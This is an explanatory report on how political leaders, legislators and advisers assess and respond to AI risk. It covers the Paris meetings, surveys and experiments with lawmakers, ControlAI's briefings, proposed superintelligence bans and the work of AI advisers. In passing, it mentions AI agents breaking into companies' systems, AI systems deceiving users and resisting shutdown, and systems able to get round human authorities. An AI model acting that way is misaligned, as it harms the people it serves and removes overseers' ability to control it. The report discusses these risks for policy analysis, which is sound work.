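The AI summit France hosted in February 2025 was mostly about opportunity. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, set a target of €200 billion for the EU. Vance said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said the technology could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if governments stopped its makers from taking risks, according to *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, a report by the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz. He wanted rules that would help AI develop, and he objected to what he saw as ideological interference with free speech.

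Sixty-one countries, including China, India and Germany, signed the summit's declaration. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vance thought Europe was regulating too much, while a British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

Macron's emphasis had changed by 9 November 2026, when he gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and online. He wrote that day that AI's rapid advance had already brought "real risks" to collective security, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers who signed it promised to tell the public about their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models and have ways to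 shut them off. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that evaluations are to cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and that the signatories will put non-sensitive results in a public repository.

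The Paris Call is also voluntary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions. According to the Canadian government's list in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), only the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the day, along with ten companies. Bessent, Burnham and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part, but their countries are not on that list, and neither are China, Google or Meta. Takaichi stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

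OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call, which have similar terms, chiefly better internal controls and outside evaluation. Macron's Paris Call goes further on publishing results, sharing warnings between countries and paying for harm. Still, the two presidents differ much less in what they have obtained from companies than in how they talk about the danger.

At the 2025 Paris summit, Narendra Modi called for applications built on open-source programs, which anyone can download and modify, because he thought they would be more transparent. He also wanted AI to run on renewable energy. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, with "people, planet, progress" as its themes. For a country that mostly uses other countries' frontier models, the pressing questions are who gets access to AI and whether it helps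 with health, farming and schools, and a leader can focus on these without having any opinion on whether humans could lose control of AI.

Xi has for some time combined calls for cooperation on AI with opposition to any one country dominating it. He listed AI among the areas for cooperation with Washington when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). In July 2026 he said no single country should dominate AI, and in Washington and Shenzhen he called for human control of the technology. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that his remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain AI. But his Foreign Ministry had responded to Trump's September posts by warning against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition". Chinese leaders can sincerely fear losing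 control of AI and also see that any agreement to slow down would set back the leading country most.

### Six explanations

Leaders may judge the evidence differently. This fits Trump's comparison with climate warnings and Bessent's view that some of the talk is exaggerated. It also fits Macron, who changed his emphasis while his country, office and party stayed the same. New evidence did emerge in those 21 months, including AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Trump, too, began to speak of guardrails after an autumn of outages. But public statements are a poor guide to what leaders believe. Trump could have written the same posts if he thought loss of control was quite likely but that admitting it would weaken him against Xi. And if he thought the danger was imaginary, it's hard to see why his accord asks companies to monitor alignment.

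A country's position in the AI industry explains some of these differences well. America has most of the leading companies, so rules that slow frontier development cost it more than anyone else, while countries behind the frontier gain if the leader waits. Trump makes this argument about China, saying that others "want to stop our progress" because America is ahead. India's position behind the frontier also explains Modi's interest in open-source tools. But Joe Biden led the same country, with the same companies, and still signed an order on AI oversight. AI mattered less to economic growth in 2023, so the two presidents did not face quite the same costs, but Biden's order still shows that being ahead doesn't force a leader to be relaxed about risk.

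Rivalry with China, which Trump mentions more than anything else, leads to his policy only if he also assumes that the country that wins the race to build a powerful AI system could control it. In that case, the country in front has little reason to agree to limits. Trump said in September that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. If neither country could control the system, racing would be worse for both than stopping together, and each should want a deal it can check. So people who agree about China's ambitions can still disagree about whether to cooperate, depending on how likely they think loss of control is. Xi faces the same rivalry and asks for joint limits, though he also has less to lose from them.

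This reasoning helps explain why Trump's language softened where it did. Rules that bind only American companies could narrow America's lead, while joint guardrails wouldn't necessarily do so. Yet the administration doesn't always put beating China first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wanted to sell American chips to China, Bessent has been more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views. In November, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

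Party ideology seems to affect which remedies leaders can accept more than whether they worry about AI. In the United States alone, it looks like a strong explanation for their policies. Barack Obama wants concrete laws on AI, and Kamala Harris called in September for a responsible slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that includes China. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* contrasts Trump's reliance on presidential judgment with the two Democrats' preference for institutions that would outlast any president. When Trump calls international rules a "globalist scheme", he is objecting to who would make them. But Republican lawmakers have also reacted to the recent warnings with alarm, and British policy has not followed the same party pattern. A Conservative prime minister founded the AI Safety Institute, and his Labour successor never passed the AI law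 he had promised.

Trump hears from donors and business allies, but commercial influence shows more clearly in the form of his policy than in its direction. At the White House lunch on 29 September, Huang sat on his right and Musk on his left, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But industry leaders disagreed about the danger. Huang and Zuckerberg played it down, while Musk, Amodei and Altman had asked for safety measures to catch up. Musk was one of the biggest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign, so his view ought to have counted for a good deal if money had settled the matter. The influence on form is visible in the accord, which contains nothing that six competing companies were unwilling to sign, and the same could be said of the Paris Call.

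The influence of advisers is the hardest explanation to test, because leaders tend to pick people who already agree with them. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order before he appointed David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his first AI czar. Bessent offers better evidence of an adviser's influence. The Los Angeles Times reported that the president's team was divided over regulation and that Bessent's preference for modest, voluntary guardrails had shaped its policy. He led the talks with China and attended Macron's meeting, and eleven days after that meeting Trump was promising guardrails with Xi. The order of events suggests that Bessent helped prepare for that promise, but it doesn't show that he changed Trump's mind, because the outages and the elections came in the same weeks and could also have influenced Trump.

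A country's position in the AI industry seems to best explain the policy its leader starts with, and the leader's judgment of the evidence seems to best explain later changes. Comparing a handful of leaders can't separate the causes further, because leaders like Trump and Macron differ in almost every way. The most useful comparisons are of one leader at two times or one country under two leaders.

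### The best case on each side

The sceptical leaders have a better case than Trump's posts suggest. A government can slow only the companies that obey it. If American companies wait and Chinese ones do not, the world gets the same dangerous systems slightly later, from developers whom Western governments can neither inspect nor prosecute. Meanwhile, everyone loses the medicines and growth that AI would have brought. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, and governments may get detailed rules wrong when the technology changes every few months. Companies that ask for regulation may also hope it will keep out smaller rivals, a concern that deserves an answer. Vance raised it in Paris, well before he called the companies' requests a Trojan horse.

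The weak point is the reliance on existing law. Prosecutors generally act after the harm, which works for fraud but not for a system that people can no longer switch off. It is also unclear whom they should prosecute when an AI agent breaks into a company against its developer's wishes. If America is a year or more ahead of China, as Trump believes, it can give up part of that lead for safety, and a delay like the six weeks Anthropic announced in November would use up very little of it. If the lead is shorter, the sceptics' worry is more serious, but Trump can hardly rely on a long lead when refusing to cooperate and a short one when refusing to slow down. His position also relies on a strong president, and he leaves office in January 2029.

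Those who worry about AI risk can argue that taking too few precautions is a worse mistake than taking too many. Unnecessary precautions would lose governments some money and time, but if the danger is real and they have taken none, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Companies can't solve this alone, because one that stops for safety may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Altman, who has strong commercial reasons to want speed, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for government help with international coordination. On this view, leaders should act if they can't rule out catastrophe and the precautions are cheap, even if they think catastrophe is unlikely.

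The sceptics' best reply is that the precautions may have serious drawbacks and may not work. Even a small chance of disaster can justify almost any measure if the possible loss is large enough, and governments could use that reasoning to halt many useful technologies. An agreement without inspection would restrain only the countries that keep their word. The Paris Call has no sanctions, and the two countries that matter most have not joined it. This is a good argument against weak agreements, but a less persuasive one against trying for agreements with inspection, which is roughly what Burnham says he wants from the G20.

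Many of the warnings are too vague to prove wrong, as sceptics also say, but Amodei gave a timeframe. He wrote in September 2026 that he worried a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, with damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more if the necessary guardrails were missing. By September 2027 it should be clearer whether he was right to worry, although if companies and governments act on his warning, the absence of such an attack will be hard to interpret.

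## What do legislators and local officials think about AI risk, and can information change it?

Legislators would have to vote on any binding rules for AI companies, but they seldom get to question Dario Amodei or receive a letter from AISI, as Burnham did. Researchers and pollsters have asked legislators and local officials about AI several times since 2021, though rarely about AI risk. A few have also tested the effect of giving them information.

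### Concern without much knowledge

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 replies in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, so the results show how opinion changed as AI became better known.

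Across both waves, 83% of officials thought AI would increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% thought it would increase misinformation, and 59% thought it would increase political polarisation. In their own communities, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 17% expected it to add some. They were more hopeful about innovation, which 62% thought AI would benefit. Almost all of these answers concern effects other than AI risk. When asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, 24% said they did not know.

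Officials became more pessimistic about AI between the two survey waves. In 2022 they split almost evenly on AI's overall effects up to 2100, with 37% positive and 35% negative. A year later, 22% were positive and 55% negative. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. The question about regulation also didn't specify a rule or who would pay for it, which made it easy to agree with.

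Just over half (52%) of the same officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. British MPs gave similar answers when YouGov polled them in 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Sunak's government was then planning to have existing regulators oversee AI. According to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), only 6% of the 108 MPs thought those regulators had the necessary skills.

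### Which answers are out of date

Much of this evidence describes views held in 2023. The least reliable figure today is probably the 57% of American local officials who thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, since many now have to decide whether to approve data centres. The officials were also judging a technology that mostly answered questions, three years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The British poll is dated because about half the members of the House of Commons were replaced at the 2024 election.

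Penta, an American consultancy, ran the largest recent survey, questioning 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers" between February and April 2026. It asked them to choose the three areas most in need of more federal regulation. According to Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), 51% chose AI, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies and 27% for healthcare costs. This is good evidence that AI has become a major subject in Washington, but it doesn't show what the respondents were worried about. They could have chosen AI because they want to protect children from chatbots or because they fear extinction.

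Members of Congress seem to mean very different things by the dangers of AI. At a House subcommittee roundtable on the subject in April 2026, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive government data. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about AI-made pornographic images of real people. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusion. His example is a kind of loss of control, but he worried that the system might be too scrupulous. The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes the discussion as turning "toward the existential".

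### Where the parties differ

American legislators initially had few party positions on AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 replies from 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They compared the replies with four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators from both parties supported AI regulation, including some of the more controversial kinds. With so few replies, the survey may mostly reflect legislators who were already interested in AI, but the case studies support the same conclusion.

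Jacobson and colleagues think agreement was easier because nobody had yet decided what sort of issue AI was. Supporters of a bill could present it as a question about insurance pricing, for example, and avoid subjects on which the parties had fixed views, such as policing. They could also call on academics, whom both sides trusted. This became harder as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from studying AI to restricting it.

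More recent polls suggest that the parties disagree mainly about who should regulate AI. In a March 2026 survey of the Ohio legislature, 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans, while 40% of Republicans preferred to leave it to the states. But only 40 members replied, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). The percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 73% is 11 people.

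Congressional aides were less divided. In a survey reported by HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% wanted a mixture of federal and state rules, with nearly equal support among Republican and Democratic aides. Another 37% wanted only federal rules, which was Trump's position. HillFaith doesn't say how many aides took part, so the similarity between the parties may be partly due to chance. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) gives the aides' average age as 27, so their views may better reflect their parties' future positions than their current ones.

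Democratic and Republican candidates for Congress look much further apart. Penta, a consultancy, used public statements to score 161 candidates in the June 2026 primaries from −100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI"). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. These scores are a rough measure, and politicians often sound more partisan in a primary. Still, the gap fits Hatz and colleagues' finding that local officials from the two parties expected similar effects from AI in 2022 and 2023 but wanted different policies.

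### An experiment with 7,300 legislators

If legislators are worried about AI but know little about it, giving them information ought to help. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, tested part of this idea in late 2021. They worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, sending each one of six versions, chosen at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

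Some versions of the email offered expert information, with neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet. Others told a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Some emails emphasized AI's economic and geopolitical effects, and others its social and ethical ones. The control group got only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021.

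The Schiffs counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than the control group. Expert information did about as well as the stories, which surprised the Schiffs because people who work on AI policy emphasize expertise so heavily. Ethical and economic emails also did about equally well, whatever the legislator's party.

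The 30% is a relative increase. If 10 in every 100 legislators engaged with the control email, about 13 in every 100 would engage with a story. Because the Schiffs randomly assigned the emails to thousands of people, the difference is very probably due to the emails and not to the kind of legislator who received them. Few studies of politicians provide such strong evidence of cause and effect.

A click shows only that someone paid attention to a story, and some of the clicks may have come from staff. The Schiffs describe the stories as "persuasive", but they did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A legislator might open a story about a wrongful arrest and decide that the police needed better software. Researchers could ask legislators afterwards what they thought, but answers are hard to get, as the 2% response to the later survey shows. A stronger test would look at what officials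 do with the information, as an experiment with Brazilian mayors did.

The stories also weren't about catastrophe. The experiment shows that a short, concrete story can get a legislator to look at AI, but it did not test how the same people would have reacted to a warning about extinction. Such a warning would have sounded much stranger in 2021 than it does now.

The Schiffs also found that legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were significantly more likely to engage, so the information appealed to those who were newer to the subject. But legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more than those that meet for only a month or so a year, so the places that most need help with AI may be the hardest to reach by email.

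### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), meets politicians in person to explain the danger and then invites them to sign a public statement. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that she and her colleagues gave in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

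The statement cites the scientists and company heads who have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. When ControlAI first showed it to a few MPs and staff, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

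García Martínez reports that many parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off, no engineer programmed it to do so. She did not test what they knew beforehand. She also quotes a Washington campaigner, writing as Mass_Driver, who in early 2025 met a member of Congress who didn't know that people cannot simply read how a language model reaches its answers. The director of another member's district office asked for help explaining what a data centre is.

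A politician's party mattered less in these meetings than García Martínez had expected. It seemed to matter more whether the politician had studied computer science, had dealt with another problem that requires international cooperation, such as climate change, or had a child working in technology. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now explains the practical next steps much earlier.

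The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Numbers then grew steadily until about 40 or 50 had signed, after which supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join when they saw people they trusted on the list. This account is plausible, but it makes the effect of the briefings hard to judge, because the information in them may have mattered less to some MPs than seeing that a friend had signed.

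In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. This rate excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began.

The same assessment compares the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, or about 45 a year. ControlAI recruited its 125 in 16 months with about three people working on Parliament. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, gathered 412 MPs' signatures and ended with the Climate Change Act three and a half years later. The comparison is useful for judging speed, but the assessors chose the other campaigns themselves and belong to a group that ControlAI staff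 helped to found, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

### What the briefings can and cannot show

ControlAI's outcome, a politician's signature on a statement about extinction, is much more meaningful than a click because it commits the politician to a position that journalists and opponents can quote. But there was no control group, so we can't tell how many signatories would have supported the statement without a meeting. Politicians who agreed to meet a campaign group about superintelligence were probably more open to its message than those who ignored the email.

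García Martínez herself mentions other developments at the time, namely the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. Some constituents were also writing to their MPs, and other groups besides ControlAI were active in Parliament. In a December 2025 debate, one MP thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI for helping to prepare the speech and urged colleagues to read the group's briefing (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

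The signatures are harder to interpret because the statement combines a claim about extinction, a claim about national security and a reminder of a government promise. A Labour MP could sign mainly because the 2024 manifesto had promised the law, and an opposition MP might sign to point out that the government had broken its promise.

Adam Zelizer, an American political scientist, spent about two years working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, which let him compare a bill's support among legislators who had heard the briefing with its support among those who had not. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) examines how staff briefings, colleagues' cues and group discussion affect the positions legislators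 take. The Niskanen Center presents his results as an optimistic account of lawmakers, though field experiments with lobbyists have not reliably found that expertise alone changes what legislators do.

ControlAI could run a similar trial fairly cheaply. It could randomly choose half of a list of parliamentarians to approach first, then count how many in each half had signed its statement or spoken about superintelligence six months later. Some of the second group would hear the message from colleagues in the first, which would make the effect look smaller than it was, but the result would still be more informative than the present total.

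There is one survey of people's views before and after a talk about extinction from AI, though the audience were not politicians. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

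This event also had no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People who choose to attend such a talk and then answer the same questions an hour later may well feel they ought to give higher ratings the second time. Still, the pattern resembles the Schiffs' finding about states with no AI laws, in that information has the most effect on people who are new to the subject.

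### How politicians handle unwelcome evidence

People who already have a view are harder to persuade. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues ran survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted figures comparing public and private service providers. Politicians with strong feelings about privatisation tended to misread figures that contradicted their views. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of their prior attitudes, contrary to what the researchers expected. One explanation is that more figures give people more chances to find something that supports what they already think.

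In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They asked the policymakers what effect they expected a development programme to have, then showed them research results. The policymakers changed their views more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

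Neither study was about AI, but both biases could matter here. A politician who hopes AI will bring growth may give too little weight to a warning, while one who is already frightened may overlook the words "highly uncertain" in a letter like AISI's. The Danish result also gives a reason to expect that briefings will become less effective. Many of the parliamentarians ControlAI met had never thought about superintelligence, so they had no opinion to defend. As parties take positions on AI, more legislators will have opinions about it, and more information may harden those opinions.

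### From concern to bills

Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to turn their concern into bills. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reported in September that Democrats and Republicans were floating proposals after that summer's hacking incidents, amid worries that developers were losing control of frontier models.

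The most sweeping of these, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more generally until the United States has safety rules. It would also seek international agreement. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the narrower Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) quotes Hawley as saying, "There needs to be legislation on this." Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

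In Britain, ControlAI's supporters have gone from signing a statement to proposing legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment to the government's cyber security bill with support from Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. According to lgonza, the amendment would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened many lives, critical infrastructure or national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected the idea of such a "kill switch". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has separately called for a new AI bill.

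In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do, covering any AI able to cause serious damage to British security by getting round, displacing or disabling the human authorities responsible. The government would also have to monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. This definition avoids arguments about how intelligent a machine has to be, but regulators would have to judge a system's capabilities in advance.

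More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government said a ban was not the right approach. Four months earlier, 93 members of the two Houses had signed ControlAI's milder statement. The signatories may not have been the same people, and the summer's incidents came in between, but support seems to have held up fairly well when the campaign asked for something much stronger. Burnham had invited MPs of all parties to join the government's discussions about AI, according to LBC.

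The bill was due to have its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. Like the American bills, it had not become law by early December. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. Ministers control most parliamentary time, so Sobel's supporters would probably need to persuade Burnham even if most of the Commons agreed with them.

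## What does an AI adviser to a head of government do?

Before a prime minister decides whether to back a bill like Alex Sobel's, somebody has to read it, find out whether regulators could enforce it, and explain the answer in a few minutes. Ministers and officials do much of this work, but several heads of government now also have a personal adviser on AI.

### The job, step by step

Companies, testing institutes and academics publish far more about AI than any leader could read, and some of it is advertising. An AI adviser's first job is to pick out the few findings that might change what the government does, then work out how far to trust them. AISI's November letter to Burnham, for example, drew on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude now does. The figures show a steep rise, but they come from the company itself. The leader will be alarmed or reassured depending on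 how much the adviser stresses the rise or who produced the figures.

The adviser then has to brief the leader, perhaps on a single page or in ten minutes before another meeting. Doubts are easy to cut when time is short, but a leader must hear them before repeating them in public, as Burnham did when he read parts of the letter to MPs.

The adviser also turns a leader's concern about AI into specific proposals the leader can approve. For example, the drafters of Trump's June 2026 order had to choose how long before release developers should share their models. For a choice like that, an adviser has to explain what the companies would lose by waiting longer and what officials could do with the extra time.

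South Korea's president has a senior secretary for AI and future planning, who spends much of their time on disputes between ministries. According to *AI 컨트롤타워 재편*, an article in the Seoul newspaper 세계일보, the secretary's main task is to connect national strategy to the ministries' policies and projects. The president's chief of staff called the post a "control tower". In practice, an adviser brings the ministries together, proposes a compromise and tells the leader if they can't agree. Ministries often settle at that point because the leader might decide against them.

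Advisers also deal with company heads and foreign governments. Clara Chappaz, who became Emmanuel Macron's adviser on AI, digital policy and economic attractiveness on 1 August 2026, is expected to help prepare the next Choose France investment summit and follow up on France's AI commitments, including those on infrastructure, according to Alliancy's *Clara Chappaz rejoint l'Élysée comme conseillère d'Emmanuel Macron*. An adviser who is trying to persuade a company to build a data centre may find it awkward to ask that company about its safety tests.

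The adviser's next task is recruiting, because few officials have worked on frontier models and those who have can earn more elsewhere. Turnover is a problem even for presidents. South Korea's national AI policy secretary, Kim Woo-chang, left on 1 November 2026 to return to academia. His successor, former Samsung executive Lee Ji-su, started work the next day, as 문 (2026) reports in *靑, 신임 '국가AI정책비서관'에 이지수 전 삼성전자 상무 임명*.

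The adviser may also write the national strategy, as Matt Clifford did for Keir Starmer, or defend someone else's. Defending a strategy can take longer than writing one, because each department will want to drop the parts that cost it money.

### What the adviser lacks

An adviser usually has no budget, department or legal power, so they can't fine a company, order a test or tell an official what to do. In Canada, a small team supports the council that Prime Minister Mark Carney set up to advise him on AI, but ministers and departments "will remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

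An adviser's rank can also make the job harder. The Korea Herald's *Lee names former Yonhap chief, ex-prosecutor to senior presidential posts* describes South Korea's senior presidential staff as equivalent to vice-ministers. The AI secretary therefore has to coordinate people who outrank her, including the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who is also a deputy prime minister. She can do this only if they believe she speaks for the president.

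The adviser's influence comes from the leader and depends on access. An adviser who meets the leader weekly and whose notes go straight to the leader can change policy, but may achieve very little if the meetings stop or a chief of staff summarises the notes first. Officials and company heads quickly notice when an adviser loses this access, and go to someone else.

An adviser's dependence on access to the leader can also distort the advice. An adviser who keeps bringing unwelcome news may get less of the leader's time and, on noticing this, may start to soften the news. Advice on AI risk is particularly prone to this, because the warnings rarely fit what a leader wants to announce.

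### Gluckman's rules for advisers without power

Science advisers have had the same problem for much longer. Peter Gluckman, a medical scientist, became the first science adviser to a New Zealand prime minister in 2009, and in 2014 he published ten principles for the job in the journal *Nature*. Judith Curry, an American climate scientist, reproduced some of them on her blog (Curry, 2014). Under these principles, advisers should keep the trust of many groups, partly by being clear about what nobody knows. Their posts should protect them from political interference and from "premature filtering", meaning that officials tone down the advice before it arrives. They should report directly to the head of government or the head of the relevant department, and they should expect to inform policy but leave others to make it.

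Gluckman had to apply that last principle in his first week. He had earlier advised the government to have folate, a vitamin that helps prevent spinal defects in babies, added to flour products, but the government announced that it would not require this. When a journalist asked how he felt, he replied that a democratic government could not easily ignore overwhelming public concern about food, and blamed medical scientists for failing to talk to the public. He tells the story in an extract published in the Science Media Centre's *Gluckman on science advice to government*.

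Penny Sackett, Australia's chief scientist, disagreed with her government in public. In 2010, after it had put its emissions trading scheme on hold, she said the country was "not acting with sufficient speed" on global warming. Physics World reports that she left within nine months, although James Wilsdon, a science advice specialist it interviewed, did not know how far her departure was linked to her criticism. Gluckman's approach preserves the adviser's access to the leader, but speaking out tells the public that the government has gone against its expert's advice, which may matter more if the danger is grave. An AI adviser who believed that a leader was ignoring a real risk of catastrophe would have a strong reason to speak out, but could probably do so only once.

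AI advisers meet some of Gluckman's standards better than others. They usually report to the head of government, which is the purpose of the post. They are seldom independent, because the leader chooses them for their shared agenda and can dismiss them at will. Gluckman would not see their lack of power as a fault in itself. In his lecture slides *Principles and Structures of Science Advice* (2018), he notes that "science alone does not make policy" and that values and politics also play a part.

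### Pielke's four roles, and one question

Four ideal types from *The Honest Broker*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., can describe what an adviser is doing at any moment. Pielke sorts the ways experts engage with policy into the pure scientist, the science arbiter, the issue advocate and the honest broker of policy alternatives. He gives the example of a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. An issue advocate would name a restaurant, while an honest broker would provide a guide to all of them.

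The roles rest on two views of what experts owe a democracy. According to a review in American Scientist, Pielke names one after US president James Madison. In this view, experts are like any other interest group and use their knowledge to advance a cause. He names the other after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who is supposed to represent the view that experts should clarify the choices and leave the decision to others.

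Suppose a leader asks whether companies should have to test a frontier model before they release it.

A pure scientist would not answer the leader directly. They might publish research on how well tests predict a model's behaviour and leave the leader to find it, so a leader would not employ one for long. Pielke doubts in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that such people exist, since whoever pays for research expects it to be useful.

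Asked whether the government should require tests of AI models, a science arbiter would answer only the parts of the question that evidence can settle and leave the decision to the leader. The arbiter could explain that testers can measure how long a hacking task a model can complete alone, as AISI does. But tests can't prove that a model is safe, because failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't show that it is absent. The results also may not hold a year later if users have given the model new tools.

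An issue advocate would answer at once. One might say that the government should require tests by law and block any model that fails, because releasing a dangerous system may be irreversible. Another would say that tests would delay useful products while Chinese developers carried on. Pielke thinks a healthy democracy needs advocacy, but each of these advocates narrows the leader's choice to a single answer.

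An honest broker would set out what the government could do and what would follow from each choice:

- Rely on existing law and prosecute after harm occurs. This costs least and acts latest.
- Ask companies for early access, as Britain has since 2023. This is quick to arrange, but a company can say no, and Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI in September 2026.
- Require tests and publish the results, but let the company decide on release. Public pressure would then have to do the enforcing.
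- Require official approval before release. This gives the government most control, along with the blame for delays and for any dangerous model it approves. It would also need many more testers.

Pielke includes in this role devising options that nobody had seen. For example, if the worry is loss of control, the broker might suggest testing a model before a company starts using it internally, because a test at release could come too late.

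Pielke also describes a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who presents a preference as if it were science. An adviser who says "the evidence shows that we must test" does this, because evidence can show what a test detects but not how much delay is worth accepting. So does one who says "the science of testing isn't mature enough for a law" but would oppose the law anyway. Pielke calls stealth advocacy the fastest route to politicising science. A leader can guard against it by asking an adviser which parts of the advice would change if the facts did.

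### Which role suits AI risk?

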